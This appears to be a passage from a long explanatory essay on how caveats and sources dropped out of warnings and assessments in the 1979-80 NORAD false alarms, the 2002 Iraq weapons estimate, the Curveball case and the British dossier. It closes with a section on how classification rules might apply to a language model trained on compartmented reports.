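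An empty display from a working sensor is just as useful. Suppose an officer watching NORAD's screen thinks an attack is as likely as not, and the satellites would miss a raid of that size one time in 100. If the satellites detect nothing, the officer's estimate should fall to about 1%.

Raw data cannot help when the sensor is wrong. The October warning that woke Odom came from a radar that had picked up an old rocket body falling out of orbit. Odom (1979) wrote in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* that one of three radars on the West Coast had reported the launch "with high confidence". An officer who looked at that radar's data would have seen the same false missile. Knowing where a report came from can still help. In June 1978, a computer error at another radar set off a conference. Odom (1978) wrote in *Daily Report Item* that an attack had looked very unlikely from the start because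 that radar should have been among the last to see one.

Experience mattered because officers had to know what a real attack would look like. Satellites should detect it first, then Pave Paws, then the northern radars several minutes later. Hart and Goldwater still found "an air of confusion" after officers had decided that the June data were false, and wondered how the officers would have coped if a real attack had followed.

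A missile from the Soviet Union would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine could take much less. The six or eight minutes spent on the November warning were about as long as Brzezinski thought the president would have in total to make a decision.

### Did the safeguards work?

Brown told Carter that the November alarm was reassuring overall, because people had been able to override a computer's mistake. Hart and Goldwater concluded that "the total system worked properly" in June, and denied that the country had been close to nuclear war. These assessments are a good answer to the claim that the alarms prove computers nearly started a war, but they are weak grounds for taking the safeguards for granted, since Brown and the senators both gave much of the credit to direct sensor data.

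GAO was more concerned than the senators, writing in its 1981 report that the false messages "nearly caused an international crisis". In 1985 its officials told Congress that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". These statements do not really contradict the senators', because bombers could have taken off without anyone starting a war.

According to the National Security Archive's summary of his work, the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that the alarms could have gone worse during a political crisis or a Soviet missile test. On 15 March 1980, between the November and June alarms, Soviet forces fired four submarine-launched missiles from the Kuril Islands in training, and one seemed to be heading towards the United States. If NORAD's chip had failed that morning, officers checking the satellites would have found real launches.

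The safeguards protected only against an American mistake. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the November alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Soviet officers who detected American aircraft preparing for war would have needed a way to learn that the cause was a false display in Colorado. Brown also worried that repeated false alarms might lead officers to ignore a real one.

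### What a learned system would change

NORAD's computers followed rules that programmers had written. A machine-learning system would instead learn from past launches and false alarms, and combine the sensors' data into one picture, perhaps with a machine-generated score. The comparison with 1979 is an analogy, but the two failures are useful because they looked so different on the screen.

The fault in June 1980 was crude, which gave officers two of their three clues. The numbers made no sense, and each command post saw a different attack. A learned system that made a mistake could show every post the same coherent attack, with launches and radar tracks in the right sequence. The November 1979 simulation is closer to that kind of error, because NORAD's staff could not immediately tell it from a real raid, and officers caught it by checking the sensors.

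A command post that uses machine learning could still keep those direct feeds beside the combined picture. But they would cost money, and officials might see them as redundant once the combined picture was usually right. Without them, the model would resolve any conflict between sensors internally. If the satellites detected nothing, the score might drop from 0.97 to 0.91, and an officer at SAC would not know why.

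Officers' skill at reading the feeds would be harder to preserve. Officers held about four missile display conferences a day in 1979 and twelve a day in the first half of 1980, including routine ones. A good learned filter would remove many of the ambiguous detections that led to these conferences, which is a benefit, but officers would also lose the practice. Exercises could replace some of that practice.

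Software could take well under a second to make the comparison that SAC's new rules required, and it could show which sensors disagreed. Leaders could use the time saved to ask questions, or they could plan to act sooner. A president who plans to launch before the enemy's missiles land has little time to question any display, however well it shows its sources. In a 1979 memorandum published by the National Security Archive (2019), Odom opposed a plan to launch American missiles on electronic warning, because the warning systems were "just not good enough" and the missiles would hit "empty Soviet silos". After the June alarms, in *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, he urged Brzezinski to back forces and communications that could survive a large attack, so that a president would not have to decide in the "five or ten minutes provided by NORAD".

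## The 2002 estimate on Iraqi weapons

In the autumn of 2002, American leaders had weeks to check a warning about Iraq, whereas duty officers in 1979 and 1980 could check a missile warning against raw sensor data within minutes. People, not software, had merged the evidence behind the Iraq warning. On 1 October, US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of joint assessment, on Saddam Hussein's nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The two houses of Congress voted to authorise war on 10 and 11 October, and the invasion began the following March.

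The estimate was wrong on almost every important point. Analysts judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, was rebuilding its nuclear programme and was developing drones, probably to spread biological agents. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* of Iraq, published in March 2005, compares these judgements with what the Iraq Survey Group found there after the invasion. Iraq had not tried to restore its ability to make nuclear weapons after 1991. The group found no biological stockpile and no substantial chemical one. The analysts were right only about missiles that could fly further than the United Nations allowed.

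Some readers of these judgements were further removed from the evidence than others. Analysts worked from the underlying reports and condensed them into an estimate of about 90 pages. They then reduced the estimate to a one-page President's Summary for George W. Bush, and on 4 October the government published an unclassified White Paper.

### Three weeks to write it

Senators, not the White House, requested the estimate. Richard Durbin asked for one on 9 September, and three colleagues soon sent similar letters. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) gives the fullest account of what followed. An estimate usually takes three to six months, but this one took about three weeks. The officers in charge built the draft largely from existing papers, sent it round on 23 September and held one all-day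 meeting of analysts two days later.

They also skipped the usual review by outside experts. The vice chairman of the National Intelligence Council, which produces the estimates, said outsiders would only have been "an amen chorus". A State Department analyst who disagreed with the judgement on drones did not join the Air Force's dissent, and blamed the speed of the process. Most analysts the committee interviewed thought more time would have improved the wording but not changed their conclusions.

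Work on the White Paper began before the estimate. The CIA's deputy director asked for it in May after a White House meeting, and an analyst worked on it intermittently over the summer. By September its summary looked weak, so the staff declassified the estimate's key judgements, the few pages of conclusions at the front, and used those instead.

### Where the caveats went

Much of the doubt about the evidence had disappeared before anyone wrote a summary. The table compares the two inquiries' descriptions of the evidence with the wording of the key judgements and the White Paper.

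| Subject | Underlying evidence | Estimate | White Paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical stocks | Mainly gaps in Iraq's accounts and estimates of what it could produce | "we have little specific information"; probably 100 tons, possibly 500 | "probably has stocked a few hundred metric tons" |
| Biological programme | Work at sites with civilian uses; mobile plants known mostly from one source | "We judge that all key aspects" are active | "All key aspects" are active |
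| Hidden weapons work | Too little information to tell hidden work from no work | "We judge that we are seeing only a portion" | "Baghdad hides large portions" |
| Drones | No report that Iraq meant them for chemical or biological attack | "probably intended to deliver biological warfare agent"; Air Force disagrees | "most analysts" believe this; no explanation of who disagrees or why |

The estimate's opening paragraph stated flatly that "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons". Two CIA analysts later told the Senate committee that this statement should have included a phrase such as "we assess", and that the body of the estimate was more careful. According to the WMD Commission, the admission that analysts "know even less about the current status of Iraq's nuclear program" than before the 1991 Gulf War came on page 13. By that point, the analysts had written twice that Iraq was rebuilding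 the programme.

The commission called one cause "layering", in which analysts built a judgement on an earlier one without carrying its uncertainty forward. One senior specialist on chemical weapons said his group had been coming to think that Iraq did not have much of a chemical programme. Reports of mobile biological plants, mostly from an informant codenamed Curveball, turned them away from that view, because they reasoned that a country hiding biological weapons was probably hiding chemical ones too.

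Suppose analysts think there is a 70% chance that such an informant is truthful. They put the chance of a hidden chemical programme at 90% if he is truthful and 40% if he is not. The overall chance is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 75%. An analyst who treats the informant's story as settled will write 90%, and readers can't tell from that figure that the doubt about him was left out.

The White Paper dropped "we judge" for an almost trivial reason. In May, the national intelligence officer for the Near East and South Asia told the drafter to avoid the first person, because nobody yet knew which part of the government would publish the paper and readers might wonder who "we" were. He told the committee that this was purely a matter of style, and that the heading "key judgments" made it obvious that everything below was a judgement. But a public paper on Iraq from 1998 had used "we" only once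 and still kept phrases such as "the evidence strongly suggests", so the drafters could have removed the pronoun and still expressed doubt.

Other changes affected the meaning more. The White Paper added that Iraq could use biological agents "potentially against the U.S. Homeland". In the estimate, analysts had tied such attacks to conditions, chiefly that Saddam feared for his regime's survival. The Carnegie Endowment (2004), a research institute, compared the two versions and found that the public one also left out the estimate's box of confidence levels.

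That box mattered to anyone deciding on war. In the declassified text, the National Intelligence Council's *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002), analysts had high confidence that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons, but low confidence in their judgements of when Saddam would use such weapons, whether he would attack the United States secretly and whether he would share them with al-Qaeda. An officer who worked on the estimate told the Senate committee that he kept the section on use out of the White Paper partly because it would show Saddam what Americans thought he was thinking. That is a reasonable fear, but as a result the White Paper described the threat to the public without the analysts' doubts about whether he would carry it out.

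### The aluminium tubes

The nuclear judgement depended heavily on one attempted purchase. In 2001 American intelligence learned that Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 tubes of 7075-T6, a very strong aluminium alloy. The UN had banned Iraq from importing them for any purpose, because tubes of this alloy more than 75 millimetres wide can be used to enrich uranium.

In a gas centrifuge, uranium gas spins inside a tube called a rotor. The heavier uranium-238 drifts towards the wall, which leaves the gas near the centre slightly richer in uranium-235, the kind needed for a bomb. Each centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so an enrichment plant links thousands of them. A rotor like Iraq's 81-millimetre tubes would need to turn about 90,000 times a minute, with its wall moving at about 380 metres per second, faster than sound. A rotor must therefore be strong and light, as must the body of a small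 rocket, which holds burning propellant under high pressure.

The CIA reported on 10 April 2001 that the tubes had little use except in uranium enrichment. A day later the Energy Department, which employs the government's nuclear specialists, judged that they were probably for something else, such as conventional weapons. By 9 May its analysts had matched the tubes to an 81-millimetre rocket that Iraq made at a plant called Nasser. The government therefore had the best explanation about 17 months before the estimate.

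The Senate committee collected the measurements:

| | Tubes Iraq sought | Rocket tubes Iraq declared in 1996 | Closest centrifuge design by Gernot Zippe | Iraq's early centrifuge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 900 mm | 900 mm | 332 mm | 651 mm |
| Inner diameter | 74.4 mm | 74.4 mm | 74.2 mm | 84 mm |
| Outer diameter | 81 mm | 81 mm | 76.2 mm | 96 mm |
| Wall | 3.3 mm | 3.3 mm | 1 mm | 6 mm |
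| Material | 7075-T6 | 7075-T6 | another aluminium alloy | duralumin |

The tubes' inner diameter is the best evidence for the centrifuge theory, since it nearly matches a rotor that Zippe, a centrifuge pioneer, tested around 1960. But the walls are more than three times too thick, which would make the rotor much heavier and harder to keep steady. Iraq could have machined them down, but then it would have had little reason to specify the original surface so precisely. Iraq had also moved on to better designs in the late 1980s, with German help, and had run a centrifuge with a carbon-fibre rotor.

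The estimate instead carried the CIA's version of the table, which left out the rocket tubes and gave Zippe's wall thickness as 2.8 millimetres, with a note that this figure was inferred. Energy Department analysts had repeatedly told the CIA that the figure was wrong, and Zippe confirmed to them that his walls were no thicker than 1 millimetre. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) had copied the 2.8 figure from the CIA in August 2001, in a paper that called the CIA's case "very compelling". This circular reporting made an analyst's error look like agreement between two agencies.

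The other arguments for centrifuges were weaker than they looked. Analysts cited the price, up to $17.50 a tube, as a sign that the tubes were a national priority, but an American manufacturer quoted $19.27 for similar tubes without the tight tolerances. They cited Iraq's use of front companies, which it also used to buy everyday goods. They took the exact dimensions as a sign of nuclear work, but American rocket engineers said that inexperienced designers often ask for more precision than they need, and UN inspectors later traced the changes to an Iraqi effort to improve the rockets without redesigning them. The claim that Saddam took a personal interest came from a single report by a foreign intelligence service. According to the WMD Commission, two CIA officers at the meeting where the service passed it on remembered the conversation differently.

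Iraq was also not known to be buying the other parts. In the committee's example, 32,000 centrifuge rotors would have required 64,000 end caps and 64,000 bearings.

The CIA had a contractor spin the tubes. By the time of the estimate, one had reached 60,000 turns a minute. In later tests a sample ran at 90,000 for 65 minutes, but others deformed at between 96,000 and 100,100, only 7 to 11% faster. The Energy Department wanted rotors to survive about 20% above their working speed, because they must run for years. Stress in the wall rises with the square of the speed, so the department's standard meant a 44% margin in stress, while the Iraqi tubes had roughly 14 to 24%. Asked why the agency had not consulted the Energy Department, the CIA's centrifuge analyst said, "We were trying to prove some things that we wanted to prove".

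Rocket specialists at the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center made the most damaging mistake. They advised that the tubes were very unlikely to be rocket bodies, which made CIA analysts surer that the tubes were for centrifuges. But the specialists did not know the dimensions of Iraq's rocket or of the Medusa, the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. A CIA officer suggested getting the Medusa's specifications, but the agency refused in early September 2002 because it had already decided what the tubes were for.

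When Iraq said that the tubes were for rockets, CIA analysts called this a cover story. They had some reason to be suspicious, because Iraq had hidden a large nuclear programme before 1991. But if Iraq would have said "rockets" whether or not it was true, analysts could not fairly count the statement as evidence for either rockets or centrifuges. The rocket explanation also did not easily account for everything Iraq did. Just before the war, Iraq was accepting lower-quality local tubes for its rockets while still trying to import the precise ones. The Iraq Survey Group attributed this mostly to bureaucratic inefficiency and engineers' fear of their superiors.

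### Who disagreed, and where it appeared

The dispute over the tubes was visible in the estimate's key judgements. They first gave the view of "most agencies" that the tubes and other purchases were "compelling evidence" of a revived enrichment effort. In a parenthesis that followed, the Energy Department agreed that the nuclear programme was under way but judged that the tubes "probably are not part of the program".

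The key judgements ended with a longer box, labelled as an alternative view, from the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR). INR thought that Saddam still wanted nuclear weapons, but that his activities did not "add up to a compelling case" for a comprehensive programme. It thought the tubes were most likely for artillery rockets. Both departments explained their reasoning at length later in the estimate. INR also called reports that Iraq was seeking African uranium "highly dubious", but this comment ended up by accident in an annex on the tubes.

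The key judgements also included the Air Force's dissent. Its intelligence director argued that the drone's small size suggested it was mainly for reconnaissance. Air Force intelligence had the most expertise on drones, as the Energy Department did on centrifuges.

The President's Summary kept one line on the tubes dispute. Mother Jones quotes it as reporting that INR and the Energy Department "believe that the tubes more likely are intended for conventional weapons". According to the WMD Commission, the summary also included INR's wider view that the evidence showed "at most, a limited Iraqi nuclear reconstitution effort".

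The White Paper referred to the departments that disagreed only as "some" specialists. The national intelligence officers told the Senate committee that naming them might have shown Iraq which cover story Americans would believe. This reason was weak by October, because Iraq had told UN inspectors about its rocket tubes in 1996 and the New York Times had described the agencies' dispute on 13 September. Lack of space does not explain the omission either, because a one-page document for Bush identified who disagreed.

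The phrase "most agencies" was misleading even in the classified text. Of the agencies that analysed all kinds of intelligence, two (the CIA and the DIA) thought the tubes were for centrifuges, and two (the Energy Department and INR) did not. There was a majority only because the estimate also counted the National Security Agency, which collects intercepts, and the agency that handles satellite images.

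The phrase also hid a conflict over the whole nuclear judgement. Without the tubes, the CIA and the DIA would not have concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The Energy Department rejected the tubes as evidence and relied on other signs, including the reports of African uranium, which no other agency gave much weight. A reader who trusted the Energy Department on tubes and everyone else on uranium would have had little evidence left beyond magnets, machine tools and the movements of some scientists. That is close to the position that INR alone held. An Energy Department analyst later conceded to the WMD Commission that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and deny that Iraq was rebuilding the programme.

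### How many people read it

Members of Congress could read the classified estimate in a secure room, but by most accounts few did. In 2004 the Washington Post, citing congressional aides, reported that no more than six senators and a handful of representatives had read beyond the summary. The number is uncertain because more senators later said they had read it. White House officials said in 2003 that neither Bush nor Condoleezza Rice, his national security adviser, had read the whole document.

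Anyone who read only the key judgements would still have seen all three dissents, but people who had only the White Paper could not find out who disagreed or, on the drones, why. Soon after Bush's speech on Iraq in Cincinnati on 7 October, senior Democrats pressed the CIA to declassify more (NNBW, *Bush Speech Overstated Iraq Report; al-Qaida Link Wasn't Definite*). The government released the key judgements on 18 July 2003, four months after the invasion (National Security Archive, *What the President Leaked*, 2006). When the National Security Archive asked for the rest, the CIA sent 93 pages, only 14 of which contained any text (National Security Archive, 2004).

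The full estimate did not contain everything leaders needed to know. According to the WMD Commission, the people who coordinated it did not know how far the biological judgements depended on a single source, or that the DIA had already found another source to be a fabricator, so even a senator who read all 90 pages could not have learned either fact from them.

### What the inquiries concluded

The Senate committee reported in July 2004 that most of the major key judgements "either overstated, or were not supported by" the reporting behind them. Analysts had presented their beliefs as facts. The committee blamed a shared presumption that Iraq had active programmes. This presumption led analysts to treat ambiguous evidence as proof and neglect their own procedures for challenging assumptions. The committee also concluded that the White Paper had misrepresented the agencies' judgements to the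 public.

The WMD Commission, led by the former senator Charles Robb and the judge Laurence Silberman, was harsher about the nuclear error. It argued that the purpose of the tubes was largely a technical question and that the critical facts were "known or knowable". It accepted that Saddam's record made it reasonable to suspect Iraq, but thought the agencies should have been more candid about how little they knew.

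It also criticised the President's Daily Brief, in which headlines were sometimes more alarming than the articles beneath them. Articles attributed information to several sources when nearly all of it came from one, and some used information from the known fabricator months after a warning about him. A leader's questions could also mislead other readers. If one official kept asking about Iraq, the answers went out as further articles, which could make the subject seem more important, or the evidence stronger, than it was.

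Leaders also saw claims that the dissenters could not check. Between July 2001 and July 2002, the CIA produced at least nine papers on the tubes, and most went only to senior officials, so analysts at other agencies could not read them. George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, testified that he had not heard of the dispute until mid-September 2002, almost a year and a half after it began.

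Neither inquiry found that officials had pressed analysts to change their judgements. This finding deserves some weight, since the commission questioned the analysts closely and they all denied being pressed. But the commission also described a climate in which challenges to the accepted view were unwelcome, and neither inquiry could determine how much the intelligence had mattered to Bush. The White House refused to give the committee the relevant Daily Briefs, and the committee put off examining officials' public statements until a second phase. The commission had no mandate to investigate how officials had used intelligence.

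### Did the missing caveats cause the war?

Paul Pillar was the national intelligence officer for the Near East and South Asia, and had told the White Paper's drafter to avoid "we". In a 2006 article in Foreign Affairs, he argued that the administration had used intelligence to justify a decision it had already made, and that the errors in the estimate therefore did little to bring about the war. He also described a subtler pressure than the inquiries had looked for, in which officials' known preferences shaped the questions analysts worked on.

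The order of events largely supports Pillar. The White House meeting that led to the White Paper took place in May. *How the White House Embraced Disputed Arms Intelligence* (Barstow, Broad and Gerth, 2004) reports that Vice President Dick Cheney told an audience in September, before the estimate existed, that the tubes were "irrefutable evidence". Bush received the page recording the dispute in early October, according to the National Journal (2006), but still cited the tubes as evidence of a nuclear programme in his State of the Union address in January. Pillar had an interest in shifting blame from analysts to politicians, although he has said publicly that he regrets his part in the White Paper.

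The political scientist Robert Jervis, who had studied intelligence failures for the CIA, argues instead in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010) that better methods would have made analysts less certain but would not have reversed their conclusion. He thinks active weapons programmes were the most plausible explanation for Iraq's past behaviour and its obstruction of inspectors. Most of the analysts' own testimony supports his view. Even INR, the boldest dissenter, thought Saddam wanted nuclear weapons.

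Jervis's argument is stronger for chemical and biological weapons than for nuclear ones. Nobody in the government had good evidence that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stocks. But a careful comparison suggested the tubes were for rockets, and without the tubes the CIA and the DIA would have had no basis for their nuclear judgement. Better work could therefore have changed that judgement, and a possible nuclear bomb was a large part of the public case for war.

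Lower certainty would have changed a reader's decision only if it fell below the level that reader required for war. If honest caveats had cut a reader's estimate of the danger from 90% to 60%, someone who required 75% would have switched to voting against war, but someone prepared to fight at 50% would not have. Bush was probably prepared to fight at the lower level, given how he treated the dissents he did see. Some members of Congress may have required more, but the war resolution passed by wide margins, 296 to 133 in the House and 77 to 23 in the Senate. Knowing about the dissents did not decide everyone's vote either. Bob Graham, who chaired the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, voted against the war, while Dianne Feinstein and John Rockefeller, who sat on the same committee and had the same access, voted for it.

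Leaving out the caveats therefore probably did more to help Bush win support for the war than to persuade him to fight it. It also weakened the public case that doubtful members of Congress could make, since they could not quote the classified dissents.

### What changed in law and in the standards

Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act in December 2004, more because of the September 2001 attacks than because of Iraq, but several provisions addressed the Senate committee's complaints. The act created a director of national intelligence to oversee all the agencies. It required the director to set up a process for alternative analysis and to assign someone to check that finished assessments described the reliability of their sources, expressed uncertainty properly and separated intelligence from assumptions. The director's office turned these duties into common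 standards in 2007, in the first version of ICD 203.

The WMD Commission feared that formal exercises in alternative analysis would not be enough, because most analysts in 2002 had thought the same thing. It wanted analysts to test rival explanations against each piece of evidence as they worked, and groups "licensed to be troublesome" to argue the contrary case. It also found that WINPAC, the CIA centre behind much of the work on the tubes, had made two analysts leave after they pressed for corrections to its work on biological and chemical weapons. By March 2005 the CIA had still not published a reassessment of the tubes.

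The agencies had already begun to change how they handled sources. In September 2004 the CIA introduced fuller source descriptions, which the commission expected to help analysts spot circular reporting. For new estimates, the agency that had collected a report now had to vouch for its source. The director of the CIA was also working on standards for electronically linking a withdrawn report to its withdrawal notice, so that anyone who opened the report would see the notice. The commission was not sure that the agencies' computer systems could make these links.

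## Curveball and a withheld British report

A notice linked to a withdrawn report reaches only people who are allowed to open that report. Long before agencies used software to merge their data, secrecy rules kept many readers from learning where intelligence came from. In 2002, these rules helped separate the people who relied on two important sources from those who could have tested them. One source was an informant in Germany, and the other supplied a report on Iraqi chemical weapons that Britain's specialists were not allowed to read.

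### How agencies hide a source

Agencies classify a document as secret or top secret according to the damage its release could do. Compartmentation further restricts a report to a list of named readers, so someone with a top secret clearance who is not on the list cannot open it. IRONBARK, the codeword for Penkovsky's material in 1962, marked a compartment of this kind. In the invented example of the missile brigade, the CIA might limit the driver's reports to 20 readers, because few people saw the launchers leave and a leak could lead the brigade's security officers to him.

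Under originator control, the agency that obtained the information also decides who else may have it and what they may do with it. A reader who wants to quote the driver in another paper or show his report to a colleague has to ask the CIA first. Foreign intelligence services attach similar conditions to what they share.

Readers usually can't check the description they get in place of a source's name, such as "a new source on trial" or "an established and reliable source". Agencies have good reason to withhold names. The Soviets executed Penkovsky, and according to the WMD Commission, CIA officers warned in early 2003 that the family Curveball had left in Iraq would be killed if his identity came out.

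### Who could question Curveball

Curveball, the informant behind most of the reports of Iraq's alleged mobile laboratories, was an Iraqi chemical engineer who wanted asylum abroad. Germany's intelligence service controlled him and passed his information to the DIA, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*. Between January 2000 and September 2001 the DIA sent out almost 100 reports from him.

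The Germans would not let Americans question Curveball. They said he would refuse to talk to Americans and spoke no English. According to the WMD Commission, a Defense Department employee working at the CIA met him in May 2000 for a medical check. Curveball had described an accident with a biological agent that killed several co-workers, and the Americans wanted to know whether he had been exposed to such an agent or vaccinated against one. The result was inconclusive, but the employee noticed that Curveball spoke excellent English and had a bad hangover.

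Nobody else on the American side took responsibility for checking Curveball. The DIA's officers regarded themselves as a "conduit" and left the checking to analysts. The analysts could judge only whether his story was consistent and technically possible, and a trained chemical engineer could invent a story that was both.

Foreign intelligence services gave several warnings about Curveball. In early 2001 the Germans reported that he was "out of control" and that they could not find him. That year two foreign services pointed out that satellite pictures showed a wall across the path his trailers supposedly took. CIA analysts speculated that the Iraqis had put up a temporary wall to fool the satellites. In April 2002 another foreign service, which still thought much of his reporting was true, wrote that some of his behaviour was typical of "individuals we would normally assess as fabricators".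 The CIA's biological weapons analysts saw messages about these handling problems, but the agency did not share them with analysts outside the CIA.

Readers of the October 2002 estimate learned none of this. The estimate called Curveball a defector "deemed credible" by the agencies, but this apparently meant only that his descriptions were technically plausible. It attributed the judgement on mobile laboratories to "multiple sensitive sources". There were four sources, but Curveball had supplied about 100 reports and the other three, one of whom was a known fabricator, had supplied one each.

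### Where the doubts stopped

The most serious warning came over lunch in late September or early October 2002. The WMD Commission's account relies on the recollection of the CIA division chief who dealt with the German service. He said its representative told him that Curveball had had a nervous breakdown and might be a fabricator, and that the service would deny this if asked publicly. The division chief passed the warning on but thought it was "no big deal" because he assumed that other sources supported the judgement and did not know how much depended on Curveball.

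On 19 December one of his subordinates argued against relying on Curveball at a CIA meeting. She said nobody had vetted him, his information had improved suspiciously over time, and he had become less helpful once he had the right to stay in Germany. An analyst from WINPAC, the CIA centre that had also backed the centrifuge theory, replied that Curveball's reports were detailed and accurate and that another source supported them. The deputy director's assistant, who had called the meeting, deferred to the analyst. The assistant's summary listed the reasons for trusting Curveball first and mentioned only later that the Germans might be losing confidence in him.

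The next day the Germans again refused access, but agreed to let the Americans use the information publicly if they protected the source. They also refused to certify the information or release the original transcripts, according to the National Security Archive. Under originator control, Colin Powell, the secretary of state, could therefore present the claim to the world even though his own government could not check it.

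Powell spent days at CIA headquarters removing doubtful material from his speech to the United Nations. The division chief says he told John McLaughlin, the CIA's deputy director, that Curveball might be a fabricator. He also says he mentioned problems with the German reporting to George Tenet, the director, the night before the speech. McLaughlin does not remember the first conversation, and Tenet denies that they discussed Curveball. The WMD Commission could not settle who was right, but it found that the criticism became milder when it was written down and as it moved up the agency. It found no evidence that the CIA's leaders had passed any of the criticism to Powell. Powell gave the speech on 5 February 2003 and included the claim about mobile laboratories.

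American officers finally questioned Curveball in March 2004, and he could not explain the wall. Travel records showed he had been outside Iraq at the time of the accident he claimed to have witnessed. The CIA withdrew his reports in May.

Five senior German officials gave a different version to Drogin and Goetz, who were reporting for the Los Angeles Times. The officials said they had warned the Americans that Curveball never claimed to have made germ weapons or seen anyone else make them. They had an obvious interest in shifting the blame, but there is other evidence that his account changed as it was passed along.

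In Britain, the Secret Intelligence Service (SIS, also known as MI6) used reports from an informant who was almost certainly Curveball. The *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), by a Committee of Privy Counsellors led by Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service, found that the reports passed to SIS got an important technical detail wrong. The laboratories the informant described would have produced a wet slurry, which does not keep as long as dried agent and is unsuitable for stockpiling. Had they known this, British analysts would have lost their main grounds for thinking that Iraq held recently made biological stocks.

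### The report Brian Jones could not read

British assessments come from the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), where the heads of the intelligence agencies sit with officials from policy departments. A JIC paper gives a single agreed position and, unlike an American estimate, does not record who disagreed. In September 2002 the committee was preparing a public dossier on Iraqi weapons for the prime minister, Tony Blair. On 11 September an official working on the draft emailed the agencies a last call for material, telling them that Blair's office wanted the dossier to be "as strong as possible" within the available intelligence. The Iraq Inquiry (2016), led by John Chilcot, a former member of Butler's committee, published the email.

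SIS issued a new report the same day. Its source, who was "on trial", passed on claims attributed to a senior Iraqi official with a background in chemical weapons. In the report, which the inquiry quotes in *Iraq WMD assessments, July to September 2002*, the official described staff working seven days a week and new facilities throughout Iraq. He also described an order, given about two weeks earlier, to stop production, clean the machines and store the remaining material. Richard Dearlove, the chief of SIS, reportedly summarised it as "Production closed down but sufficient stocks already."

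SIS expected the source to deliver much more material soon, so it restricted the report to a very small group of senior readers. The group did not include Brian Jones, who ran the branch of the Defence Intelligence Staff (DIS) that specialised in nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. When he returned from leave on 18 September, six days before the dossier's publication, his staff told him that parts of it went further than the evidence.

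Jones put his objections in writing the next day. He had seen no intelligence that "shows" Iraq had continued to produce chemical agent since 1998, although he thought it probably had. His managers told him that a report he could not see justified the firmer wording. The Committee of Privy Counsellors concluded that Jones was right about the wording and that specialists should have seen the report.

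Jones could not read the report, so he could not ask whether the Iraqi official was in a position to know, or point out that the same report described an order to stop production. If specialists had seen it, they might also have helped SIS to judge its new source. The source's second report, on 23 September, mentioned glass containers, and SIS received questions about them in early October. Armies do not typically put chemical agents in glass, but the Hollywood film *The Rock* had shown them stored that way.

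Blair knew more about this source than Jones did. Dearlove briefed him on 12 September, stressing the source's potential importance but adding that he was still unproven. Blair could therefore have questioned the report, but the people best able to suggest questions did not have it. Butler's committee thought people may have given the source more weight than usual because the dossier was half written at the time.

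SIS withdrew both reports in July 2003 because it no longer trusted the chain of people behind them. The supposed Iraqi informant denied providing the information. Dearlove told Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee about the withdrawal that month. But according to the Iraq Inquiry, the committee's September report cited the restricted intelligence in support of Jones's managers and did not mention that SIS had withdrawn it. Blair and his defence secretary, Geoff Hoon, learned of the withdrawal only as a result of Butler's review, as the inquiry records in *Iraq WMD assessments, October 2002 to March 2003*.

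If Jones had read the report in time, he might have changed the dossier's wording more than its conclusion, because he too thought that Iraq was probably producing chemical agent. But if the dossier had said "probably" instead of "shows", Parliament and the public would have known that the conclusion was uncertain.

### The 45-minute claim

The dossier's best-known claim was that Iraq could deploy some chemical and biological weapons within 45 minutes of an order. It came from a source whom SIS considered established and reliable, but he was quoting someone else. In the original report, munitions took 20 minutes on average, and 45 at most, to move into place for an attack. The report did not specify which munitions, or where they would move from and to.

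The JIC's drafters judged that the 45-minute claim referred to battlefield munitions, such as artillery shells, kept in stores near the troops, but they left this judgement out of the JIC's paper of 9 September and the dossier. Some newspapers then took the claim to cover ballistic missiles, and on the morning of publication a speaker on BBC radio linked it to British bases in Cyprus. A time of 45 minutes would have been surprising for missiles, but the Committee of Privy Counsellors noted that a well-organised army unit might hope to be faster with shells. Blair said he did not know until after the war that the claim concerned battlefield weapons.

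The words "battlefield munitions" would not have exposed anyone, so secrecy does not explain this omission. Butler's committee quoted a witness's suggested wording, which attributed the claim to "a source" and described the nature of the weapons as unclear. That wording is 17 words longer than the JIC's sentence. The committee called the claim a rare exception in several hundred JIC papers on Iraq, which had generally reported the original intelligence correctly.

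SIS withdrew the 45-minute report on 28 September 2004. By then, according to the BBC's *Chilcot report*, there were concerns that the main source had coached his informant or misreported him, or that the informant had made things up. The JIC could not easily have spotted such problems in 2002, because its members and drafters did not fully know the background of key informants. SIS's own checks had also weakened because, after budget cuts in the mid-1990s, the officers who checked reports worked for team leaders whose job was to produce them.

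### What a model has seen

A person who has read three restricted reports can write a paper that draws on only one of them. It is harder to be sure that a language model has done the same, because it can repeat or paraphrase material from its training data.

Intelligence Community Directive 505, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), sets a rule for this at American agencies. Each agency's chief AI officer must decide whether a model has a "reasonable potential" to reveal or recreate classified data it has been exposed to. If it does, staff give its output the highest classification and most restrictive markings found in that data. If not, they mark the output as they would similar work done without AI.

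Suppose analysts start with an even chance that the missile brigade is about to fire, and a model has been trained on these three reports:

| Compartment | Report | Effect on the odds of firing |
|---|---|---|
| AMBER | The driver saw the launchers leave | Multiplied by 3 |
| BIRCH | A satellite picture shows fuel trucks beside them | Multiplied by 2 |
| CEDAR | In an intercepted call, the commander discusses an exercise | Divided by 12 |

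If the reports are independent, the odds are 3 × 2 ÷ 12, or 1 to 2, a 33% chance of firing. A reader cleared only for AMBER asks the model whether the brigade will fire. The answer carries all three markings, so the reader cannot see it. The reader then asks which night the launchers left. The driver's report alone is enough to answer this, but the answer still carries all three markings, because the rule applies the markings of every report the model was given, even those it didn't use.

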